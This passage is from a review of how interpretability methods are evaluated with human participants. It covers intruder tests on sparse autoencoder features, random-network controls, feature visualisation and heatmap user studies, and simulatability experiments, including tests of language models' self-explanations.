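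Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves, on 56 features from a small language model. They found 65% of the intruders overall and 78% when the feature was most active, while guessing would give 20%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose also gave the task to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the 56 features correlated at 0.85 with the human scores, though it did worse than the humans on most features. They found this reassuring because it suggests that language models are not detecting convoluted patterns that people can't see. They consider human judgement the gold standard and accept language models as judges only as long as the two agree. Coherence scores for topic models also agreed with people until the topic models changed, which is a reason to keep checking.

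The intruder tests are not directly comparable, because both the material and the participants changed:

| Study | Items shown | Guessing level | Participants | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 6 words | 17% | 8 Mechanical Turk workers per topic | about 80% for one of the three models |
| Hoyle and colleagues | 6 words | 17% | At least 15 Prolific workers per topic | 70–80% |
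| Prouteau and colleagues | 5 words | 20% | 5 philosophy students | 69–90% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 5 passages | 20% | The researchers | 65% |

Two researchers who know what SAE features usually look like may do better than crowdworkers would. They also saw the same feature more than once, so they could learn from earlier rounds, although they shuffled the order to limit this.

### Patterns in random networks

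A feature with a recognisable pattern seems to show something the language model has learned. Researchers can check this by looking for such patterns in a network that has learned nothing, following the same logic as the scrambling test for heatmaps.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was wider for small models with 70 million parameters than for the largest, which had 6.9 billion.

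The random networks' features tended to respond to one word or a few. A network with random weights still receives the same input each time a word appears, so a feature can come to respond to that word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell almost to chance. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract patterns, but the standard score didn't reflect this difference. Features that respond to a single word would presumably also be among the easiest in an intruder test that highlights the words.

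*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, also compares SAEs from a trained model with SAEs from a random one. The automated interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained model's SAEs. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a known concept such as the sentiment of a text, separated the two much more clearly.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. They fixed the directions that represent the features at random values in one version, fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature in another, and let the directions move only a little from their random starting points in a third. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The rest of each SAE still learned from the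 data, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested an SAE with no training at all, its scores were markedly worse than those of trained SAEs, though still above zero.

The random controls show that a high interpretability score can't establish that a feature reflects something the network learned unless a random control scores clearly lower on the same test. SAE features may still be meaningful. Language models produced the scores in all of these comparisons, so human participants might see a difference between the features and the controls.

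### One neuron, several meanings

An earlier experiment of this kind did have human participants, but they were the researchers themselves. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed sentences from several sources to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the ones that activated a given neuron most strongly.

The top sentences for neuron 221 among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from novels were about characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Any one of these sets would have suggested a convincing explanation of the neuron. The neurons that the group examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text.

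One experiment measured how easily people see patterns by showing two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. Others contained the sentences that most strongly activated a *random direction*, an arbitrary weighted mix of all the neurons in the layer, and the rest contained sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Only one annotator found a pattern in another 38% of the random sets, so at least one person found a pattern in about half of them.

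Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar representations, so the ten sentences furthest in almost any direction will resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the representation space, so the furthest sentences in the same direction differ between collections. The annotators had seen real patterns, but these reflected similarities among nearby sentences rather than what the neuron encodes.

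An intruder test would not have exposed the illusion if all the sentences had come from one collection. A participant who saw four questions about songs and one about something else would have found the intruder, so neuron 221 would have passed. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

### What a recognisable pattern leaves out

Success in an intruder test shows that the passages that activate a feature share a property people can recognise, but not that the feature activates whenever that property is present. In safety work, a feature that seems to detect harmful requests is of limited use as an alarm if it misses many of them.

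Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on text similar to passages that activate them. They gave a language model passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The true share could well be higher, because they excluded many rare features and features that needed more context than a short passage provides.

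The new passages might have been poor imitations, so human annotators compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from ones that did, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. The features were therefore missing text that people could hardly tell apart from the text that activated them.

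An intruder test also doesn't measure what the model does with a feature. A feature can respond reliably to legal language and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature's activity and check whether the output changes as the feature's apparent meaning would predict. Paulo and Belrose mention a more drastic version from their related work, where they replaced the features' real activity with activity predicted from explanations while the model was running. If the explanations captured what mattered, the model should have worked almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative.

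Tests that intervene on the model also need a random control. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that measures whether editing an SAE's features can change a specific fact in the model's output without disturbing others. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

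## Visual explanations tested on crowdworkers

Intruder tests measure whether people can recognise a pattern. Researchers studying vision networks have used a slightly harder test, in which people look at pictures that are supposed to show what a unit detects, then predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. The pictures are often feature visualisations, which are synthetic images designed to activate the unit strongly. Supporters of the method believe that these images isolate the cause of the response. For example, a unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the eyes or the whole face. Photographs rarely settle the question because they usually show both, whereas a synthetic image could contain only eyes.

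### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic images with ordinary photographs. They used GoogLeNet, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each trial went as follows:

1. The participant sees two photographs. One activates a certain unit very strongly and the other very weakly.
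2. Beside them are nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The reference images are either all synthetic or all photographs.
3. The participant picks the photograph that she thinks activates the unit strongly, and says how confident she is.

Ten people took the test in a laboratory. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. With no reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and, on correct answers, 3.7 seconds faster on average. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images.

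A second experiment tested 23 people. Those who knew about convolutional neural networks (CNNs) did no better than those who didn't, which suggested that crowdworkers could take the test too. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 260 Mechanical Turk workers, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

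One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats real images. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the network's behaviour, but it doesn't address the claim that synthetic images isolate the cause, since a participant could match dogs with dogs without knowing which part of the dog matters.

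The 2021 study therefore included a second task to test this claim. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding about a sixth of the picture. In one copy the patch covered the spot that most affected the unit's activation, and in the other it covered the spot that affected it least. Workers had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit detects dogs' heads, the right answer is the copy with the head still visible.

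Fifty workers did this with synthetic reference images, 50 with photographs, 50 with a mixture of the two, and 50 with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. The last 50 had no reference images.

| Task | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs (laboratory) | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between two photographs (Mechanical Turk) | not tested | 65% | 84% |
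| Choose between two hidden patches (Mechanical Turk) | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The mixed and blurred images gave the same 66–67%. Synthetic images were no longer worse than photographs, but they were no better either, even though this task should have suited them best. The workers' lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

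Workers without reference images still scored 60%, presumably because they could guess that a network responds to the main object in a picture. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules of this kind, which use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden scores 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Workers shown the synthetic images scored about 4 points higher than either rule.

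Feature visualisation looks very useful in the laboratory test when compared with no reference images, but it looks worse than photographs, which take almost no effort to produce. A researcher who leaves out the photographs will get only the favourable result. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced a newer way of generating synthetic images called *MACO*, left them out. It gave the hidden-patch task to 191 Prolific workers, who saw the older synthetic images, one of two versions of the new ones, or nothing. A good result could therefore show only that the new images improve on the old ones.

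### Larger networks are no easier to interpret

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether units are easier to understand in the larger vision networks built since GoogLeNet. There was some reason to hope so, because a larger network has room to give each concept its own unit, and networks trained on more data classify images more as people do. Mechanical Turk workers did the two-photograph task for nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had been trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. About 30 workers judged each of 84 randomly chosen units per network.

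With photographs as reference images, workers scored about 80% on all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images, even for a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Other researchers had expected this network to produce clearer synthetic images. Its synthetic images did help more than those of the same network with ordinary training, but photographs remained far better.

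The 80% figure also makes the networks look more interpretable than they are, because it comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the two test photographs came from the very top and bottom of a unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of the unit's activation. ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs, so about 13,000 would activate the unit more strongly than these. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder photographs might activate the unit for some unrelated reason, which would make the test unfair, but they found no separate cluster of activations that would suggest this. Workers had learned what the strongest examples had in common,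 but much less about how the unit behaves otherwise.

### Believing wrong predictions

Most visual explanations that users will see explain a prediction rather than a single unit. In the bird experiments in *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues tested two methods that produce heatmaps (GradCAM and BagNet) and two that produce prototypes (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the exact scores it added.

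Workers either judged a single prediction on a four-point scale (the *agreement* task) or tried to pick the correct prediction out of four (the *distinction* task, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time). About 50 workers took part in each study.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species chosen, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
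| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. But no group judged the same predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show that the explanations caused the trust. People may tend to say that a computer is right with or without an explanation.

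Giving workers more information helped only a little. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, some workers also saw three example photographs of the predicted species. With GradCAM, these workers believed 83.2% of the correct predictions, a clear improvement, but still believed 63.2% of the wrong ones.

For the two heatmap methods, Kim and colleagues also asked workers which of the four species the model had chosen. When the GradCAM model was wrong, workers identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the true species only 26.4% of the time. The heatmaps carried information about the model's choice but almost none about whether it was correct. BagNet should have been easier, since its prediction is always the species with the reddest heatmap. But even on photographs the model classified correctly, workers identified its choice only about half the time, apparently because the top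 four heatmaps looked too similar.

The problem with prototypes was that people's judgments of which patches look alike differed from the models' scores. These explanations are supposed to make sense because people can see the resemblance between matched patches. For ProtoTree, the correlation between workers' similarity ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. Workers didn't seem to have trouble with the tree itself, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree.

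Despite these results, workers valued having explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes how Kim and colleagues presented the prototypes. It points out that they grouped the prototypes by species and hid the similarity scores, although many such models weigh all their prototypes together and use the scores to decide. Workers therefore saw something different from the model's actual process. The paper also argues that people's ratings become unreliable when researchers ask them to grade vague concepts on a fine scale. Kim and colleagues had a good reason to simplify the explanations, because the originals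 overwhelmed people in pilot studies, which is itself a finding about the originals. But as a result, the figures for prototypes describe a simplified version that nobody would use in practice.

### Learning to predict the model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) similarly criticize simplifying explanations before testing them. They also worry that leaving an explanation on the screen during a test can give away the answer. They propose letting people learn from explanations, then testing them without the explanations.

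A Mechanical Turk worker first studies five images, each with the model's prediction and a heatmap. She then sees seven new images without heatmaps and predicts what the model will say about each. She does this three times, with new training images each time, and can look back at earlier ones so that the test doesn't depend on memory. Other workers go through the same sessions without heatmaps. The score after K training images is a ratio:

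Utility-K = (accuracy of workers who trained with explanations) / (accuracy of workers who trained without)

Accuracy here means agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right. In one experiment, workers who had trained with GradCAM were 77.6% accurate after the first session and those without heatmaps were 55.7% accurate, a ratio of 1.39. A ratio of 1 would mean that the explanations made no difference. The overall utility score is the area under the curve across the three sessions.

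A third group saw a *placebo explanation*, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. It was a heatmap of the parts of the image that would naturally catch a person's eye. If heatmaps only made people look more carefully, the placebo should have worked as well as the real ones.

Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods in three scenarios, with 30 workers for each method in each scenario. In the first scenario, the model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it classified leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, and the aim was to understand its mistakes. The scores for some of the methods were:

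| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image, which makes the heatmap cleaner.

Heatmaps helped most with the huskies and wolves. People naturally look at the animal, and a heatmap that highlights the snow corrects them at once. With the leaves, heatmaps helped mainly at the start. After one session, workers with GradCAM scored 81.9%, against 70.1% for those without heatmaps, but by the third session the lead was under 4 percentage points. Those without heatmaps had mostly worked out the rule from the examples.

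On the ImageNet mistakes, no method scored above 1. The difference between scenarios probably comes from what a heatmap can show. It marks *where* the important pixels are, which was enough to explain the model's behavior on the wolves. When a model confuses two objects, the heatmap may highlight a sensible area without showing which texture or shape in it led to the mistake. The group's own analysis is consistent with this. They measured how complex the heatmaps were and how hard it was to tell *what* in the highlighted area mattered, and these measures were better than standard faithfulness tests at predicting where heatmaps would fail.

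The placebo results rule out extra attention as the reason for the large gains with the wolves. Colin and colleagues also infer that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the placebo scored slightly below 1 in two scenarios and slightly above it in the third. With 30 workers answering seven questions per session, each accuracy figure has a standard error of around 3 points, so differences this small could be due to chance.

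### Heatmaps against similar photographs

Photographs were a strong baseline for heatmaps too. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 Prolific workers to decide whether a classifier's label was right. Every worker saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the image's three *nearest neighbours*, the training images with the same label that the classifier represented most similarly.

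The heatmaps came from GradCAM, Extremal Perturbation, and a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture. The last of these did not use any information about the classifier, so it served as a placebo. Half of the workers judged everyday ImageNet pictures, and the other half judged pictures of dog breeds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
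| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object (placebo) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours helped more than GradCAM or the placebo. The differences between the three kinds of heatmap were small enough to be due to chance, so a heatmap of the classifier had no measurable benefit beyond pointing out the main object. A separate group of 11 AI experts also did better with nearest neighbours than with GradCAM.

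None of the explanations helped people on the dog breeds, and both Extremal Perturbation and the nearest neighbours made them less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that workers could check labels for everyday objects against what they already knew, but few of them knew 120 breeds. The percentages are easy to misread because only a third of the images had a correct label. Another third were ordinary images that the classifier had mislabelled, and the rest were *adversarial* images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. If the questions followed that mix, anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs.

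The group also estimated how people would do on unaltered ImageNet pictures in their natural proportions, where most of the classifier's labels are right. The classifier alone, with its label accepted whenever its confidence passed a threshold, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%, so about half of the gain came without heatmaps. The placebo heatmap also produced a gain of at least 6 points over the classifier alone, so it is doubtful that the rest came from people learning about the classifier.

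Nguyen and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient after pilot participants found their heatmaps too noisy to be useful. Yet both methods helped Colin's workers predict the leaf model's outputs. A method that doesn't help people check labels can still help them learn about a model, so a pilot on one task is a poor reason to rule it out for another.

### Why automatic scores missed this

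Researchers usually compare heatmaps using automatic scores, but these experiments give little reason to trust those scores. Nguyen and colleagues found that three common scores correlated poorly with how well people did, and Kim and colleagues found much the same. Colin and colleagues tried faithfulness scores instead, and none predicted when a heatmap would help. Borowski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Biessmann and Refiano (2019) in which scores calculated without human judgement did not match people's rankings.

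The scores that Nguyen and Kim used measure whether a heatmap falls on the object. In the *pointing game*, a heatmap counts as correct if its brightest point lies inside an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object. This is weak evidence that the heatmap helps someone judge a prediction, because a heatmap for the wrong label usually falls on the object too. In the *HIVE* supplement, on ImageNet pictures that the model classified correctly, GradCAM's heatmaps for the right label passed the pointing game 95% of the time, and those for the runner-up label passed 93% of the time. A worker choosing between the two labels needs the heatmaps to differ, and the score doesn't measure that.

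Faithfulness scores, such as those based on masking the highest-ranked pixels, are calculated from the model alone, so they don't measure whether people can take in an explanation and learn from it. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation but no use to anyone.

An automatic score can work if it imitates the human task closely. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built one for the two-photograph test. They had a practical reason, since testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Their program compares each test photograph q with the strongly activating reference images E⁺ and the weakly activating ones E⁻, using a measure of visual similarity that other researchers had tuned to human judgements. If s is the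 average similarity, the program first calculates how much better a photograph fits the strong set than the weak set:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then turns the difference between the two test photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the photograph that strongly activates the unit, q⁻ is the other photograph, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set α, the only adjustable number, using human answers for 5% of the units tested in 2023. The *Machine Interpretability Score* is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

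Across individual units, the score correlated at 0.80 with the workers' accuracy. Random variation in the workers' answers would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the score on units that no worker had seen. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of two networks and gave them to 236 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks with better classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units.

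The score succeeds where the others failed because it uses human judgements twice, in the similarity measure and in α, and because it predicts one specific task. That also limits what it can show. It uses the most extreme photographs, as the easy version of the human test did, and units that were easy in that version were not reliably easy when the 2023 study made the test harder. A high score means that people could recognise a unit's strongest examples, but not necessarily that they could predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

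## Predicting what a model will do: simulation tests

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers call a model *simulatable* to the extent that people can do this. Colin and colleagues tested simulatability with photographs. Two years earlier, Hase and Bansal (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) had tested it with text and tables of data. They put much of their effort into making sure participants couldn't do well for the wrong reasons.

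### What was wrong with earlier tests

The most obvious problem is *answer leakage*, where the explanation gives away the output. Forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it is vulnerable to this. A LIME explanation, for example, usually comes with the model's predicted probability, so a participant can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same items that were explained to them. In their own forward test, they explained one set of items and tested people on another.

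According to Hase and Bansal, earlier simulation studies also lacked a baseline because none had measured how much people learn from examples without explanations. Someone who reads 16 film reviews along with the model's verdicts may notice, without any explanation, that the model misses sarcasm.

Participants can also succeed by ignoring the model and guessing the true label. Hase and Bansal's film-review model was right 81% of the time, so a participant who judged every review correctly would predict the model's output correctly 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers this strategy's accuracy to 50%.

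The last problem is that letting participants skip inputs can inflate a method's score. The Anchor method explains a prediction with a rule, such as "if the review contains this word, the model will almost certainly call it positive". The rule doesn't apply to reviews without the word. If participants can skip those, a method will look excellent even if its rules cover very few reviews. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, which the original test of Anchor did not.

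### The forward and counterfactual tests

Hase and Bansal used two models. One classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested LIME, Anchor and three other explanation methods. The *decision boundary* method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. The *prototype* method, adapted from ProtoPNet, shows the saved example that the input most resembles. The *composite* method combines the other four.

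The forward test has four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction.
2. Without looking back, she predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. She studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. She predicts the output for the same new inputs again.

Hase and Bansal estimate the effect of the explanations as the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. They attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but participants had also seen the examples a second time. No group repeated the steps without explanations, so some of the gain could come from practice.

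In the counterfactual test, the participant sees an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. She predicts the model's output for the edited version, then predicts it again after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the edits change the model's prediction, so someone who always answers "same as before" scores 50%.

One item began with the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model called positive. A program then swapped some words for related ones, which produced "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model called this version negative, and participants had to predict that. None of the explanations made it easy:

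- Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive prediction. The edit had removed that word, so the rule no longer applied.
- LIME listed five words, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. Nobody would guess from such small weights that changing these words would flip the prediction.
- The decision boundary method showed a different edit that made the prediction negative, with "sappy" in place of "bittersweet". It was hard to tell whether the two edits were alike in any way that mattered to the model.
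- The prototype method showed a favourable review of another film and marked no words as important.

When they could see the explanations, participants answered correctly 7 times out of 13, and no method improved on their earlier accuracy. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish sufficient from necessary conditions. The word "bittersweet" may have been enough for the model to predict positive, but participants needed to know what the model would predict without it.

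The explanations helped more with "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model also classified as positive. LIME showed that "funny" and "moment" easily outweighed "sucks". The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the two positive words, so the prediction was likely to stay positive, and it did. With LIME or a prototype, 5 of 6 answers were right, compared with 3 of 6 before.

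Hase and Bansal kept sentences that no critic would write, such as "vibrant with devoid events". They did so because a model produces an output for any input, and they wanted to test people's predictions across all of its behaviour.

### Two clear gains and many uncertain results

The participants were 32 trained undergraduates, not crowdworkers. Hase and Bansal required at least one course in computer science or statistics because some explanations involve conditional probabilities. The students took the tests in person for $15 an hour, after a screening test of whether they understood the task. Some took a second test with a different task and method, bringing the total to 39 usable tests and 2,166 responses.

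The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both tasks, so every response counts twice.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
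| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only LIME on the income data (11.25 points) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (9.53 points) produced gains clearly above zero. Even these gains are uncertain, because the interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points and, with 20 comparisons in the table, we would expect one to reach significance by chance even if no explanation had any effect.

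The other 18 results are weak evidence that the explanations don't help. Each combination of task and method had about four tests, far too few to detect a modest effect. On film reviews, for example, the decision boundary method could have lowered accuracy by 15 points or raised it by 11, and an 11-point gain would be about as large as LIME's best result. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously.

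Prototypes helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may work only when people can see them next to the input. Some students also said it was hard to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict. Colin and colleagues later avoided this problem by letting workers look back.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The composite was among the highest rated but produced no clear gain in accuracy. On film reviews, accuracy differed by somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that ratings predict whether people will answer correctly, though a small relationship remains possible.

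### Making explanations wrong on purpose

Hase and Bansal couldn't tell whether an explanation failed because it misdescribed the model or because people misread it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) by building a task in which they knew the correct explanation.

The researchers recruited 200 people with university degrees through Prolific and showed them jagged curves, each with one section highlighted. Participants had to predict whether an AI would assign each curve to Class A or Class B. There was no AI. The researchers had added a peak to each Class A curve and a valley to each Class B curve, then hidden these among random peaks and valleys of similar size. The highlight was supposed to show which section the AI had used. It could stay on the screen during the test because it didn't reveal whether the added shape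 was a peak or a valley.

For one group, the highlight covered the added shape exactly. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the shape. Everyone made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the last 20 counted.

| Overlap with the added shape | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
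| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the experiment couldn't show whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real.

The averages combine uneven individual scores. Of the 51 participants shown a fully correct highlight, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, a score that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate explanations therefore reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's score a little.

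This is better evidence than earlier comparisons that correctness matters. Colin and colleagues found no link between faithfulness scores and people's performance, but their heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity. In this experiment, only the position of the highlight changed. However, every group saw a highlight, so it is unclear whether badly placed highlights misled people or just didn't help them.

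Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 good predictors in the 100% group, 12 correctly named the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words because the task was abstract. Others may have learned to match the highlighted shapes to the labels without working out what the shapes had in common.

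These results make simulatability harder to interpret as a measure of understanding. Someone with a high score can predict the model on inputs like those in the test, but may still have the wrong rule and mispredict the model on other inputs. A low score doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong, since more than half of the people given a perfect explanation scored below 80%. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting and never mentioned the curve underneath, so they may not have understood how to read the explanation.

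Participants' own impressions were a poor substitute for testing their understanding. In the 55% group, where accuracy was close to chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### Language models that explain themselves

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed measuring a language model's explanations of its own answers by their *counterfactual simulatability*, meaning how well they let people predict the model's answers to related questions. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a new question. If the explanation doesn't support an inference, the person can mark the new question "unsimulatable". *Generality* measures how far the explanation extends to new questions, and *precision* measures how well the person's inferences match the model's answers. A test that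 lets people skip questions needs both scores, because a very narrow explanation could score well on precision alone.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that this approach measures readers' accuracy only when they have the explanation, so it lacks the no-explanation baseline that Hase and Bansal called for. They also think some of the new questions test the wrong thing. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover.

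Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation, as a baseline, and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

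The improvement, which Hong and Roth call modest, is only about 15 more correct answers out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. The increase in confidence is much larger and more worrying. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive detail in an explanation can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

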